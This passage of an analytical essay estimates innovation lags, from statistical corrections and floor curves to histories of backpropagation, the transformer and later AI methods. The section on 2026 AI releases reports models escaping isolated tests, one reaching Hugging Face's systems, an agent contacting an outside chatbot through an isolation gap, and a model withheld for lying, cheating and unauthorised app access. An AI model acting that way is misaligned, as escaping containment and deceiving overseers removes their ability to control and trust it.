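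If the researcher also has a list of ideas that have not yet become products, the researcher does not need to divide. A finished product contributes f(lag), and an unfinished idea contributes 1 − F(C − s), the probability of a lag longer than the time so far. Statisticians call these unfinished cases right-censored. Censoring is a smaller problem than truncation because the data still include the slow cases.

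Duration models can also handle rough dates. The electric knife in Kohli's data was invented and launched in the same year, so its recorded lag is zero and the logarithm of that lag is undefined. Since the dates give only the year, the true lag could be anything under a year. A duration model can use the probability that the lag falls between zero and one year, so products with a recorded lag of zero don't have to be dropped.

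The correction depends on the shape of the distribution, and truncated data contain little information about the missing long lags. Two distributions might fit the finished products equally well but lead to different estimates of how many ideas will take 40 years. Charniga and colleagues recommend fitting and comparing several distributions, publishing estimates with and without the correction, and giving a range of percentiles along with the average.

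The most useful result for a forecast is a prediction interval, the range within which a single new case should fall with a stated probability. It has to include both the uncertainty about the trend and the ordinary variation between products. For a product invented in 2017, the simple invention-year line through Kohli's 32 products gives a central estimate of 4.0 years and a 95% prediction interval from below zero to about 18 years. A lag can't be negative, so the lower end is another sign that a straight line is the wrong shape. The upper end is more informative, because even an 18-year lag for such a product would hardly contradict the trend.

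A duration model would replace that interval with one that stays above zero and allows for truncation. It would still describe only ideas that became products, because Lynn's and Kohli's lists include no others.

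## Whether the lag has a floor above zero

An exponential curve through Lynn's averages never reaches zero, but given enough time it gets as close to zero as anyone likes. Real lags might stop falling well before that, because some of the work between a discovery and a product takes time however badly people want to finish it. A curve with a floor allows for this by adding a constant to the exponential:

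L(t) = c + a·exp(−kt)

L(t) is the innovation lag t years after the first measurement. The floor is c, the initial gap between the lag and the floor is a, and k sets how quickly that gap closes. With c = 5, a = 32 and k = 0.024, for example, the lag starts at 37 years, falls to about 21 after 30 years and about 8 after a century, and never goes below 5. With c = 0, the formula is the plain exponential. With a negative c, the curve crosses zero at a specific date, and c is no longer a meaningful floor.

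### Fitting a floor to Lynn's averages

The formula has three unknowns and Lynn's study supplies three averages, so one curve should usually pass through all three exactly. His incubation periods averaged 30, 16 and 9 years, and the midpoints of his time periods are 1902, 1932 and 1954.5. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Incubation falls by 14 years over the first 30 years and by 7 over the next 22.5, so the first fall is twice the second.
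2. On the curve, the first fall divided by the second is (e^(30k) − 1) ÷ (1 − e^(−22.5k)), because a and c cancel out. This equals 2 when k is 0.0153.
3. The first fall is also a × (1 − e^(−30k)), or 0.368a. Since that fall is 14 years, a is 38.0.
4. The curve starts at c + a = 30, so c is −8.0.

This curve passes zero in about 2004 and levels off at minus eight years, which would mean that companies eventually start developing products eight years before the discovery. That makes no sense as a floor, and the estimate is also unstable. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress printed whole years, so "30" could stand for anything from 29.5 to 30.5. Rounding alone could put c, the level where the curve flattens, anywhere between −35 and +1, and the date the curve reaches zero anywhere from about 1983 to never. If the last group belongs at 1947.5 instead, c drops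 to about −300.

The totals (37, 24 and 14 years) cause a different problem. They fall by 0.433 years per year between the first two midpoints and by 0.444 between the last two. A curve that approaches a floor has to flatten, but this decline gets very slightly steeper, so no such curve passes through all three totals. Fitting software would keep lowering c indefinitely, and the curve would approach the straight line that reaches zero in about 1987. Shifting each total by half a year in whichever direction helps most produces a solution, but its floor is about −50 years.

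None of this is evidence against a floor. If a forecaster picks the floor in advance and fits only a and k, using logarithms as for the plain exponential, quite high floors fit tolerably well:

| Floor chosen, years | Largest miss at Lynn's averages, years | Lag for 1970, years | Lag for 2017, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (straight line) | 0.1 | 7.3 | −13.3 |
| 0 | 1.9 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 11.7 | 7.2 |
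| 8 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 9.1 |

Each of Lynn's averages probably has a standard error of about 3 years, so the data can't rule out any of these rows. A floor only becomes visible once lags get near it, and Lynn's data end too early for that. The curves with floors of 0 and 8 years are just over a year apart in 1970 and 4.4 years apart in 2017. If lags vary as much as Battelle's nine did, it would take roughly 150 innovations from around 1970 to tell the two curves apart, but only about 13 from around 2017. Even these numbers are too low, because they assume both curves are known exactly.

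### The argument from stages

The parts of the lag give a better argument for a floor than the totals, which can't settle the question. Nearly all of the fall in Lynn's totals came from incubation, which shortened by 21 years, while commercial development shortened by 2. If only incubation keeps shrinking, the total will level off near the length of commercial development.

The commission's table gives seven averages for that development time, split by period, type of market and source of funds. All seven lie between 5 and 8 years, while the matching incubation averages range from 9 to 30. So development took about as long for consumer products as for industrial ones, and about as long with public money as with private. On this argument, the floor is 5 to 8 years. The exponential fitted to incubation alone gives 2.2 years for 2017, so adding development time would bring the total for that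 year to about 7 to 10 years.

The two periods could behave differently because incubation is mostly waiting, while development requires repeated building and testing. The wait can disappear altogether if everything an idea needs already exists when the idea arrives. But engineers can't fix a fault before a test has revealed it, so more money shortens development without eliminating it. The flat trend in Kohli and colleagues' household products gives this some support.

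The weak point is the assumption that development time stays constant. Lynn's figures fell from 8 years to 5 between the last two groups, and an exponential curve through them gives 3.9 years for 2017. Because the groups are small, a difference of two or three years could easily be due to chance, but so could the apparent stability.

Software makes the objection much stronger. A company that has designed a new dishwasher still has to equip a factory, buy parts and get the machines into shops, whereas a software company can copy a finished program at almost no cost and send it to customers the same day. It can also release an unfinished version to a few users and fix it as they complain, so that part of the development happens after launch. Development of products like this could take months, or weeks, without contradicting the argument from stages. That argument supports only the weaker claim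 that some work always remains, and that how much depends on the kind of product.

If four products in five reached the market immediately and the fifth took 16.5 years, the average lag would be 3.3 years, even though no product had a lag close to that. An average can level off above zero just because some industries are slow, and it can start falling again if fast products become a larger share of the sample. Individual products can therefore have lags shorter than the floor in the average.

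### Energy, crops and drugs

Some kinds of product still have very long lags. Gross, Hanna and colleagues, in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, traced 13 technologies from the first laboratory prototype to wide use, which they define as 20% of the highest number ever in service (or of the highest capacity, for power stations). The whole journey took between 20 and 69 years, with a median of 32. Only the part before market introduction is comparable to an innovation lag, and it ranged from 5 years to 37. Six of the 13 show the spread:

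| Technology | First prototype | Years to market | Years to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television | 1988 | 5 | 20 |
| Lithium-ion battery for consumer devices | 1979 | 12 | 27 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 18 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 22 | 40 |
| Car, United States | 1885 | 23 | 69 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 37 | 55 |

The car and the television, at the two extremes, are not energy technologies in the usual sense. The four ways of generating electricity took 39 to 55 years in all, and a median of 24 to reach the market, compared with 12 for the nine other products. Gross and colleagues suggest that electricity generation took longer because power stations last for decades, so utilities replace them slowly, and because large units take time to scale up. The car's figure is 23 years partly because they date its market from the Ford Model T in 1908, several years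 after the American car industry began selling cars.

Lags fall in this sample too. The car, the cathode-ray television and the video recorder took an average of 23 years from prototype to market, while the six consumer products invented from 1964 onwards averaged 9. Gross and colleagues noticed that newer products seemed faster but warned that 13 cases were too few to confirm it. They also chose technologies that had already succeeded, so right truncation may account for part of the fall. Still, the fall is large, and it occurs after a working prototype exists, in the stage that the argument from stages treats as at least partly fixed. All 13 technologies took at least five years, but all of them are physical.

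The lag depends as much on what the product has to do as on when someone invented it. Lithium-ion batteries took 12 years to get from a 1979 prototype to consumer electronics and, according to International Energy Agency figures that WIPO reproduces, 29 years to reach electric cars. The agency's longest lag from prototype to market is 62 years, for direct reduced iron, which is made without melting the ore.

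Laws can also set the length of the lag. European rules restricted the use of natural gas in power stations from 1975 to 1990. Britain's first commercial combined-cycle gas plant, which recovers waste heat to generate more electricity, opened in 1990, and the technology was in wide use there five years later. Better engineering would have made little difference to the opening date while the rules were in force.

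Genetically modified crops take 16.5 years to get from discovery to approval, partly for biological reasons. Breeders have to adapt each crop to local soil, climate and pests, and a field trial can't be shorter than a growing season. Regulators then need time to examine the results, as they did with the pesticides in Klein's review.

Drugs have a similar constraint. A developer normally has to test a new drug on people in successive phases, from a few volunteers to large trials that compare it with existing treatment or a placebo. If a regulator wants to know how patients are doing after a year, the trial takes at least a year plus the time to enrol them. Software that finds promising molecules faster shortens the search but not the year of follow-up. AI products that need this kind of evidence will have the same floor as drugs, even if the floor for chatbots turns out to be lower.

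### What remains for an AI model

Suppose a researcher has an idea for a better language model. Before customers can use that model, a company has to train it, test it and decide to release it. If the idea needs more computing power than the company owns, someone has to build a data centre first.

Construction is the slowest of these steps, but it isn't part of every lag. A data centre is a complement that many ideas share. Most new ideas can use machines that are already running, so building time delays the ideas that only work at a larger scale than anyone has tried. For those ideas, construction is part of the wait for complements, which can be long.

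Training time depends on the amount of computation and the number of chips. A run that needs 100 million chip-hours would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, on 100,000 chips. Doubling the chips would cut that to three weeks at best. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so extra chips can speed up a step but can't run thousands of steps at once. A company with more chips may well choose to train a bigger model in the same six weeks. Ideas that don't need a training run, such as a new way of prompting an existing model or connecting it to other software, could reach customers within days.

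Testing and release review come next, and in 2026 they became more demanding at OpenAI. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's procedures, describes three stages:

1. Researchers train and test the model in an isolated environment.
2. Employees use it for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.
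3. The company releases it to the public.

A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards. The second stage is partly meant to show how the model behaves in ordinary work before OpenAI decides whether to release it. OpenAI also brings in outside testers for its most capable models. If the evidence falls short, the company can stop training or withhold the model.

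Astra gives a rough idea of how long the last steps before a launch take. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that on 7 August the company determined that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed after further evaluations that it did. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, so it needed stronger safeguards. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, dates the launch of GPT-6 Astra to September, before two smaller models that came out in the week of the 21st. The launch therefore came at least 25 and at most 51 days after OpenAI's determination on 7 August.

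That interval only approximates the time from trained model to release. Some training of Astra models continued in August, so the version that customers received may have been finished well after the 7th. But the company already had a model to assess before that date, and the interval leaves out any earlier testing. It does show that a company can take a model with an unusually serious risk through its final checks in weeks.

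The gaps between releases are an even worse guide to the lag. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models in September and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. A company that starts a new model every month and spends a year on each will also release one every month. Because projects can overlap, short gaps don't show how long ago the ideas in each model first appeared.

OpenAI did not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI would not release the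 model. Its lag is therefore right-censored, and counting only launched models would make release reviews look quicker than they are. The ideas behind the model could still reach customers in a later one, after a longer lag than planned.

Interruptions during training also add time. In July, an OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and wrote that the new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Monitoring also uses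 computing continuously, an amount OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, this either slows the work or reduces how much gets done.

For an AI model that customers use over the internet, the evidence from 2026 suggests a minimum lag of weeks or months, though most of it comes from one company. Lynn's 5 to 8 years of commercial development don't apply here. In a forecast that counts in years, a floor of a few months is hard to distinguish from zero.

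The formula treats c as a constant, but for AI it may be rising. The 2026 delays happened because the models had become more capable, so further progress could bring longer reviews. Governments may add their own. In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). A staggered release also makes it harder to define when the lag ends, since the first approved customer gets the product before the general public.

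However, OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, which could make testing much faster and shorten the lag. A review also lengthens the lag only if other work has to stop for it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The delay may be small if staff can prepare most of this documentation while the model is still training, but each review adds its full length to the lag if they need results from the finished stage before they can start writing.

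## From backpropagation to ImageNet, and from the transformer to ChatGPT

Backpropagation took decades to get from its first publication to the ImageNet contest of 2012. Training runs and safety reviews add weeks or months to an AI lag, so other causes account for nearly all of that time. The transformer was in use in a public chatbot within five and a half years of its publication. The argument for early transformative AI depends on lags falling, as they appear to between these two cases. The size of the fall depends on the dates chosen, and its cause matters even more, because whatever sped up the transformer may not speed up the next idea.

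### Backpropagation, 1970 to 2012

The lag could be measured from any of four publications. In his 1970 master's thesis, Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Finland, described an efficient way to work backwards through a long calculation and find how much each step affects the result. He was studying how rounding errors build up in computers and did not mention neural networks, according to *Who invented backpropagation?*. The thesis was in Finnish, and almost nobody cited it before the 2010s, according to *backstory of backpropagation*, an online history of the method.

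Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation independently in 1971 and briefly discussed its use for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis. He then struggled to publish it until about 1982, the year the psychologist David Rumelhart reinvented it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made the method popular with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, published in *Nature* on 9 October. They trained some very small networks. One learned to tell whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical, using all 64 possible patterns. Another learned who was related to whom in two invented families. It trained on 100 of the 104 facts about them and got the other four right.

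The fourth candidate is the first of these to use real images. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network trained at AT&T Bell Laboratories to read digits from zip codes on US mail. It misread 3.4% of the test digits. The finished network ran on a signal-processing chip in a PC attached to a video camera and read 10 to 12 digits a second.

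The usual end date is September 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built the network at the University of Toronto. Programs could guess five of 1,000 categories for each photograph, and AlexNet's guesses missed the right one 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. That end date gives a lag of 23 to 42 years, depending on the start date.

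AlexNet was not a product, however, and backpropagation had been in commercial use since the 1990s. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, describes a system that reads the amounts on bank cheques. (Its "graph transformers" are unrelated to the transformer of 2017.) A bank began using the system in June 1996, and it later read millions of cheques a month. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes an estimate that Le Cun's technology at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States.

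| Clock starts | Years to the cheque reader, 1996 | Years to AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Linnainmaa, 1970 | 26 | 42 |
| Werbos, 1974 | 22 | 38 |
| Rumelhart and colleagues, 1986 | 10 | 26 |
| Le Cun and colleagues, 1989 | 7 | 23 |

Only the middle column measures an innovation lag as Enos or Lynn would have understood it. AlexNet marks the point when most computer-vision researchers accepted the method, which is closer to wide use. Even that date is debatable. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network researcher in Switzerland, points out that a network from his own group had already won contests in recognising Chinese handwriting and traffic signs in 2011. He also says in *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) that the group had used it in 2010 to improve defect detection for the steelmaker ArcelorMittal. Moving the end date by a year or two makes little difference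 to a lag of 26 years.

### What AlexNet had and 1986 lacked

In a prologue to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) write that backpropagation disappointed people in the 1980s because networks with many layers needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". Many researchers had concluded that such networks were too hard to train.

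The published descriptions of the networks are detailed enough to estimate how much more. For AlexNet, the calculation is as follows:

1. Adding up the work in each layer gives about 0.72 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, to classify one image.
2. Training takes about three times as much work per image, because the backward pass costs roughly twice as much as the forward pass.
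3. Krizhevsky and colleagues went through their 1.2 million images about 90 times. The total is 0.72 billion × 3 × 1.2 million × 90, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ multiplications.

The same method gives rough totals for the earlier networks:

| | Family trees, 1986 | Digits, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training examples | 100 | 9,840 | 1.2 million |
| Numbers describing each example | 36 | 256 | 150,528 |
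| Adjustable weights | About 600 | 2,578 | 60 million |
| Multiplications in training | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 8.7 × 10¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

AlexNet did nearly three times as much arithmetic to label a single photograph as the family-tree network did in its whole training.

The digit network trained for three days on a Sun workstation, which works out to about 340,000 multiplications a second. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken about 22,000 years. The signal-processing chip that ran the finished digit network could do at most 12.5 million a second, which would have cut the time to about 600 years. Even the Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1986, would have needed about eight years at its peak speed of 1.9 billion operations a second. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet in five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), video-game chips that do many simple calculations at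 once.

Labelled photographs were just as scarce. Until shortly before AlexNet, sets of labelled images typically had tens of thousands of pictures. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began building ImageNet in 2007 and planned to pay students to check images her team found through web searches. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. They finished in about two by hiring people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and could afford to have three people look at each of 14 million images. So ImageNet depended on complements of its own that didn't exist in 1986, a web full of photographs and a cheap way to pay strangers to label them.

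*How small is big enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2025) describes computing power and labelled data as successive bottlenecks. By its account, GPUs eased the shortage of computing power around 2010, and open collections of labelled images then let researchers show what the old theory could do.

Hinton's own list of what went wrong, reproduced in lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, includes labelled data sets that were thousands of times too small and computers that were millions of times too slow. These figures are close to the estimates above, since AlexNet had 12,000 times as many examples as the family-tree network and its GPUs ran about 1.5 million times faster than the Sun workstation. A 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, gives lower figures of hundreds of times for data and thousands for computer speed. The exact factor matters little here, because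 nobody in 1986 could have closed even the smaller gaps.

Some methods were also missing. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The older, S-shaped units respond less and less as their input grows, which slows learning. In a test on a smaller network, the new units reached the same training error six times faster. AlexNet also used two methods to reduce overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. One was dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The other was training on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of each photograph. The team also had to write its own GPU code for the network's main operation.

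### The transformer, 2017 to 2022

Vaswani and colleagues posted the transformer paper on 12 June 2017. Three later events could stop the clock:

- On 25 October 2019 Google announced that its search engine was using BERT, a transformer that its researchers had published a year earlier, to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. The lag is 2.4 years.
- On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened an interface to its language model GPT-3. Developers whom the company had approved could send text to the model and build its replies into their own products. The lag is 3.0 years.
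- On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. The lag is 5.5 years.

Google Search is the best match for "first commercial use", although most users would not have noticed a change. Translation services may have started using transformers earlier and with less publicity, which would shorten the lag further. ChatGPT, like AlexNet, marks the point when the technology drew wide attention. It fits the strict definition poorly because it launched as a free service, and OpenAI didn't sell a paid version until February 2023.

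The start date is also debatable. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio used attention for translation in 2014, in an older type of network that read one word at a time. Schmidhuber dates the transformer to March 1991, when he published networks that he considers equivalent, except for one normalising step, to transformers with a simplified form of attention. He has an obvious interest in the claim, and standard transformers include operations that his networks lacked. Still, anyone who dates backpropagation from an obscure Finnish thesis should at least consider an equally obscure starting point for the transformer.

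| | Backpropagation, years | Transformer, years |
|---|---|---|
| Popular paper to first commercial use | 10 (1986–1996) | 2.4 (2017–2019) |
| Popular paper to famous result | 26 (1986–2012) | 5.5 (2017–2022) |
| Forerunner to first commercial use | 26 (1970–1996) | 29 (1991–2019) |
| Forerunner to famous result | 42 (1970–2012) | 32 (1991–2022) |

Comparing the popular papers is fairer, because Linnainmaa had backpropagation itself, while the 1991 networks are only relatives of the transformer. By the popular papers' dates, the lag fell to between a fifth and a quarter of its earlier length. Mixing the rows makes the drop look much larger, since the lag from Linnainmaa to AlexNet is more than 17 times the lag from Vaswani to Google.

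### What was already in place in 2017

The transformer needed GPUs, and by 2017 any large technology company had plenty. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger translation model on eight GPUs in three and a half days, using about 50 times as much computation as AlexNet. The transformer suited GPUs because it could process words in parallel during training, whereas older language networks had to finish one word before starting the next, which left most of a GPU idle.

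Useful products took far more computing power than the first transformer. OpenAI used about 14,000 times as much to train GPT-3, only three years later. GPUs had become a few times faster, but most of the increase came from running thousands of them at once, in a cluster that Microsoft provided. OpenAI could therefore make up most of its shortfall with money, which researchers in 1989 could not have done. AlexNet took 2.7 million times as much computation as the 1989 digit network, and no laboratory could have bought 2.7 million workstations, so backpropagation had to wait for better chips.

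The data was even easier to obtain. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word in a text, and the text already contained the right answer, so nobody had to label anything. Most of its training text came from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that had been copying web pages since 2008. ImageNet had required two years of paid labelling and contained much less information.

Distribution needed little new work either. Amazon had been renting out computing over the internet since 2006, and software companies were used to sending requests to someone else's servers. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, far too many for a customer's own computer, but customers only had to send and receive text. ChatGPT needed only a web browser, and more than three billion people were already online in 2017. By contrast, banks that wanted the 1996 cheque reader had to install it as part of a line of machines from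 the manufacturer NCR.

Free software packages such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already carried out backpropagation automatically, so researchers with a new design no longer had to write their own code for it or for the GPU.

### Complements or the calendar

The transformer's shorter lag has two possible explanations. The whole process of turning ideas into products may have sped up, so that almost any AI idea from 2017 would have moved quickly. That would justify extending the trend to new ideas. Alternatively, the lag may depend on which complements an idea still lacks, and the transformer happened to lack few. In that case, an idea from 2027 that needs something nobody has built could take as long as backpropagation did.

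Comparing different uses of the same idea keeps the start date the same. After the paper that popularised it, backpropagation took 10 years to read bank cheques and 26 to recognise photographs well. Reading cheques was much less demanding. The cheque reader's network had about 401,000 connections, so it did roughly 1/1,800 of AlexNet's arithmetic for each image. Its designers trained it on 500,000 pictures of single characters, a feasible number to collect in the 1990s. In tests it read 50% of cheques correctly, got 1% wrong and passed the other 49% to human clerks, which was enough to save a bank money.

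In June 2017, the month of the transformer paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system from human preferences. People compared two examples of the system's behaviour, and it learned to produce more of the kind they preferred. The first experiments used video games and simulated robots. OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for its paying customers in January 2022, a lag of 4.6 years, almost twice the transformer's 2.4. The method had little commercial use in text until there was a language model good enough to be worth training with human preferences, and GPT-3 was not released until 2020.

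The two main cases also look more alike if the lag is measured from the arrival of the last major complement. AlexNet won its contest three years after Li's team published ImageNet, and less than two years after Nvidia released the GPU model it ran on. Alexander Wissner-Gross, who compared the ages of the datasets and algorithms behind several AI breakthroughs, likewise found that the datasets were much newer. The transformer had most of what it needed from the start, and its lag was 2.4 to 5.5 years. By this measure, there is no clear speed-up between 2012 and 2022.

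The complements explanation fits the period from 1974 to 1986 badly. The family-tree network of 1986 needed only about 260 million multiplications and 100 training examples. A large computer of the early 1970s could do at least a million multiplications a second, so it could have finished in under five minutes. Werbos could in principle have run the 1986 demonstration in 1974. The 12-year delay came from rejected manuscripts, researchers who didn't know about each other's work, and doubts that lasted even after Rumelhart rediscovered the method. When Rumelhart told Hinton about it in 1982, Hinton argued that it would not work and spent much of the next few years on a different approach. When Hinton later asked his research group for a volunteer to program it, nobody agreed. Faster communication has probably shortened delays of this kind, which gives some support to the calendar explanation.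 The complements explanation fits the years after 1986 much better.

Hindsight is also a problem, because it is easy to label whatever came just before a success as the last missing complement. The comparison between cheques and photographs is less open to this objection, since anyone in 1989 could have said that photographs would need bigger networks and more examples.

The two explanations are also not fully independent. Complements accumulate, so more of what an average idea needed was probably available in 2017 than in 1986, and that alone would make average lags fall over time. But the fall would not extend to an idea that needs a new kind of chip, robot or laboratory, however late in the trend it comes.

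### Further ideas as the bottleneck

Some evidence suggests that backpropagation was held back mainly by a lack of other ideas. Two of the four items on Hinton's list concern methods: researchers had chosen the starting weights badly and used the wrong type of unit. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units. They add that without the altered copies of photographs, overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network.

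But several of these ideas were much older than AlexNet. Schmidhuber traces rectified linear units to Kunihiko Fukushima's work in 1969, and identifies a method Stephen Hanson published in 1990 as an early version of dropout. These ideas attracted little attention for decades, perhaps because researchers couldn't yet train the huge networks in which dropout helps prevent overfitting. Researchers also needed computers and data to find out which ideas worked. The test in which rectified linear units learned six times faster used CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures that Hinton's students helped create in 2008. Souza and colleagues argue that this set, small enough for a personal computer, let researchers refine designs like AlexNet before trying them on ImageNet.

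The closest thing to a controlled test came in 2010. Many researchers then believed that deep networks first had to be trained without labels. Dan Cireşan, in Schmidhuber's group, skipped that stage and trained deep networks with plain backpropagation on GPUs. The networks set a new record on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The algorithm was 40 years old, and the main change was faster hardware. Digits are much easier to recognize than photographs, though, so this doesn't prove that speed alone would have been enough for ImageNet.

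Better measurements exist for the period after AlexNet, and they show a larger role for ideas. The research group Epoch AI analysed about a hundred computer-vision models and attributed roughly 45% of the progress on ImageNet to more computing power, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. Better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months, though the uncertainty is wide (4 to 25 months). Epoch also cites a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that later methods could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation.

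If we divide the earlier estimates by this factor of 44 to see roughly what better methods could have done in the 1980s, the Sun workstation would still have needed about 500 years to match AlexNet, but the Cray-2 only about two months. So with the methods of the late 2010s, a very well-funded laboratory might have overcome the shortage of computing power in 1986, but it would still have had no ImageNet to train on. Epoch's 10% for data doesn't contradict this, because every model in its analysis already had ImageNet.

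Ideas look more like the bottleneck for language models. GPUs, web text and the online public had all existed for years before the transformer appeared in 2017, but no earlier design could make full use of them. The innovation lag leaves out those years because it is measured from when the idea appears. The transformer's lag is therefore short partly because the idea came after the other things it needed.

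ChatGPT required more ideas after the transformer. In 2018 OpenAI and Google showed that a transformer could first learn from a large amount of general text and then adapt to a specific task with little extra training. Learning from human preferences then made the models much better at following instructions. In a 2022 OpenAI test, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. GPT-3 had been available to developers since June 2020, so learning how to make such a model useful to ordinary people probably took much of the two and a half years before ChatGPT.

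## More AI intervals, and how the fitted curves score

Backpropagation and the transformer supply only two AI lags. Alexander Wissner-Gross dated six more in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, all leading to well-publicised achievements between 1994 and 2015. For each achievement he gives the age of the main algorithm and the age of the main dataset:

| Achievement | Algorithm | Age of algorithm, years | Age of dataset, years |
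|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, human-level speech recognition | Hidden Markov model | 10 | 3 |
| 1997, Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search | 14 | 6 |
| 2005, Google translates Arabic and Chinese | Statistical translation | 17 | 0 |
| 2011, IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! | Mixture of experts | 20 | 1 |
| 2014, GoogLeNet labels photographs | Convolutional network | 25 | 4 |
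| 2015, DeepMind's program plays Atari games | Q-learning | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | 18 | 2.7 |

The algorithm lags got longer, the opposite of what Lynn found, with a least-squares line rising by about 0.6 years per year. This doesn't show that AI researchers were slowing down, because all six algorithms date from 1983 to 1992 while the achievements are spread over 21 years, so the later achievements had to come from older algorithms. If all six algorithms had appeared in the same year, the lag would have risen by exactly one year per year.

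Wissner-Gross used the ages to argue that datasets may have held AI back more than algorithms did. His dating helps that argument, because he counts algorithms from an early predecessor and datasets from their latest edition. He counts Watson's documents as one year old because of a recent update, although they included Wikipedia, which began in 2001, and Project Gutenberg, which began in 1971. DeepMind's program used a variant of Q-learning, a method from 1992 for learning which actions lead to rewards. DeepMind first published that variant in 2013, and counting from then would give a lag of two years, the same as for the dataset.

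Before the transformer appeared, he also suggested that existing algorithms might be enough for machines to pass standardised exams or write long stories within a few years, given the right training data. The systems that eventually did both were transformers trained on web text, so they needed a new design as well as the data.

### Seven further intervals

Few of Wissner-Gross's achievements were products. A closer measure of innovation lag runs from when researchers first publish an idea, in a form close to the one used, to when customers or the public can first use a product based on it. Most of the following cases still involve a judgement about dates.

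**Long short-term memory (LSTM).** *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) described a neural network with gates that learn when to store and release information, which helps it handle long sequences. *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015) reports that Google rebuilt its voicemail transcription with LSTM networks and roughly halved the error rate. Google had too few voicemails to train the networks, so it asked users to donate theirs in bulk. The lag from the 1997 paper to the 2015 report is 18 years.

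Beaufays also writes that LSTM first launched in Android's speech recogniser in May 2012, which would shorten the lag to about 14.5 years. This date is doubtful because Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015), in *Google voice search*, describe the 2012 change as a move to ordinary deep networks. In a technical paper from the same year, they write that LSTM networks had recently been shown to work better than ordinary deep networks.

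**Diffusion.** Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, gradually destroyed the structure in data and trained a model to reverse the process. A model trained this way on pictures can turn pure noise into a new picture. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), the company began inviting a million people to its image generator on 20 July 2022 and sold them 115 extra generations for $15. The lag from the March 2015 paper is 7.4 years. A timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) puts the paid beta in June instead, which barely changes the lag. The same timeline shows that diffusion models overtook the leading earlier type of image generator only in April 2021, about six years after the paper and 15 months before the paid product.

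Researchers applied diffusion to text in February 2021. Four years later, the start-up Inception launched Mercury, a commercial diffusion language model. The lag is ten years if counted from the 2015 paper.

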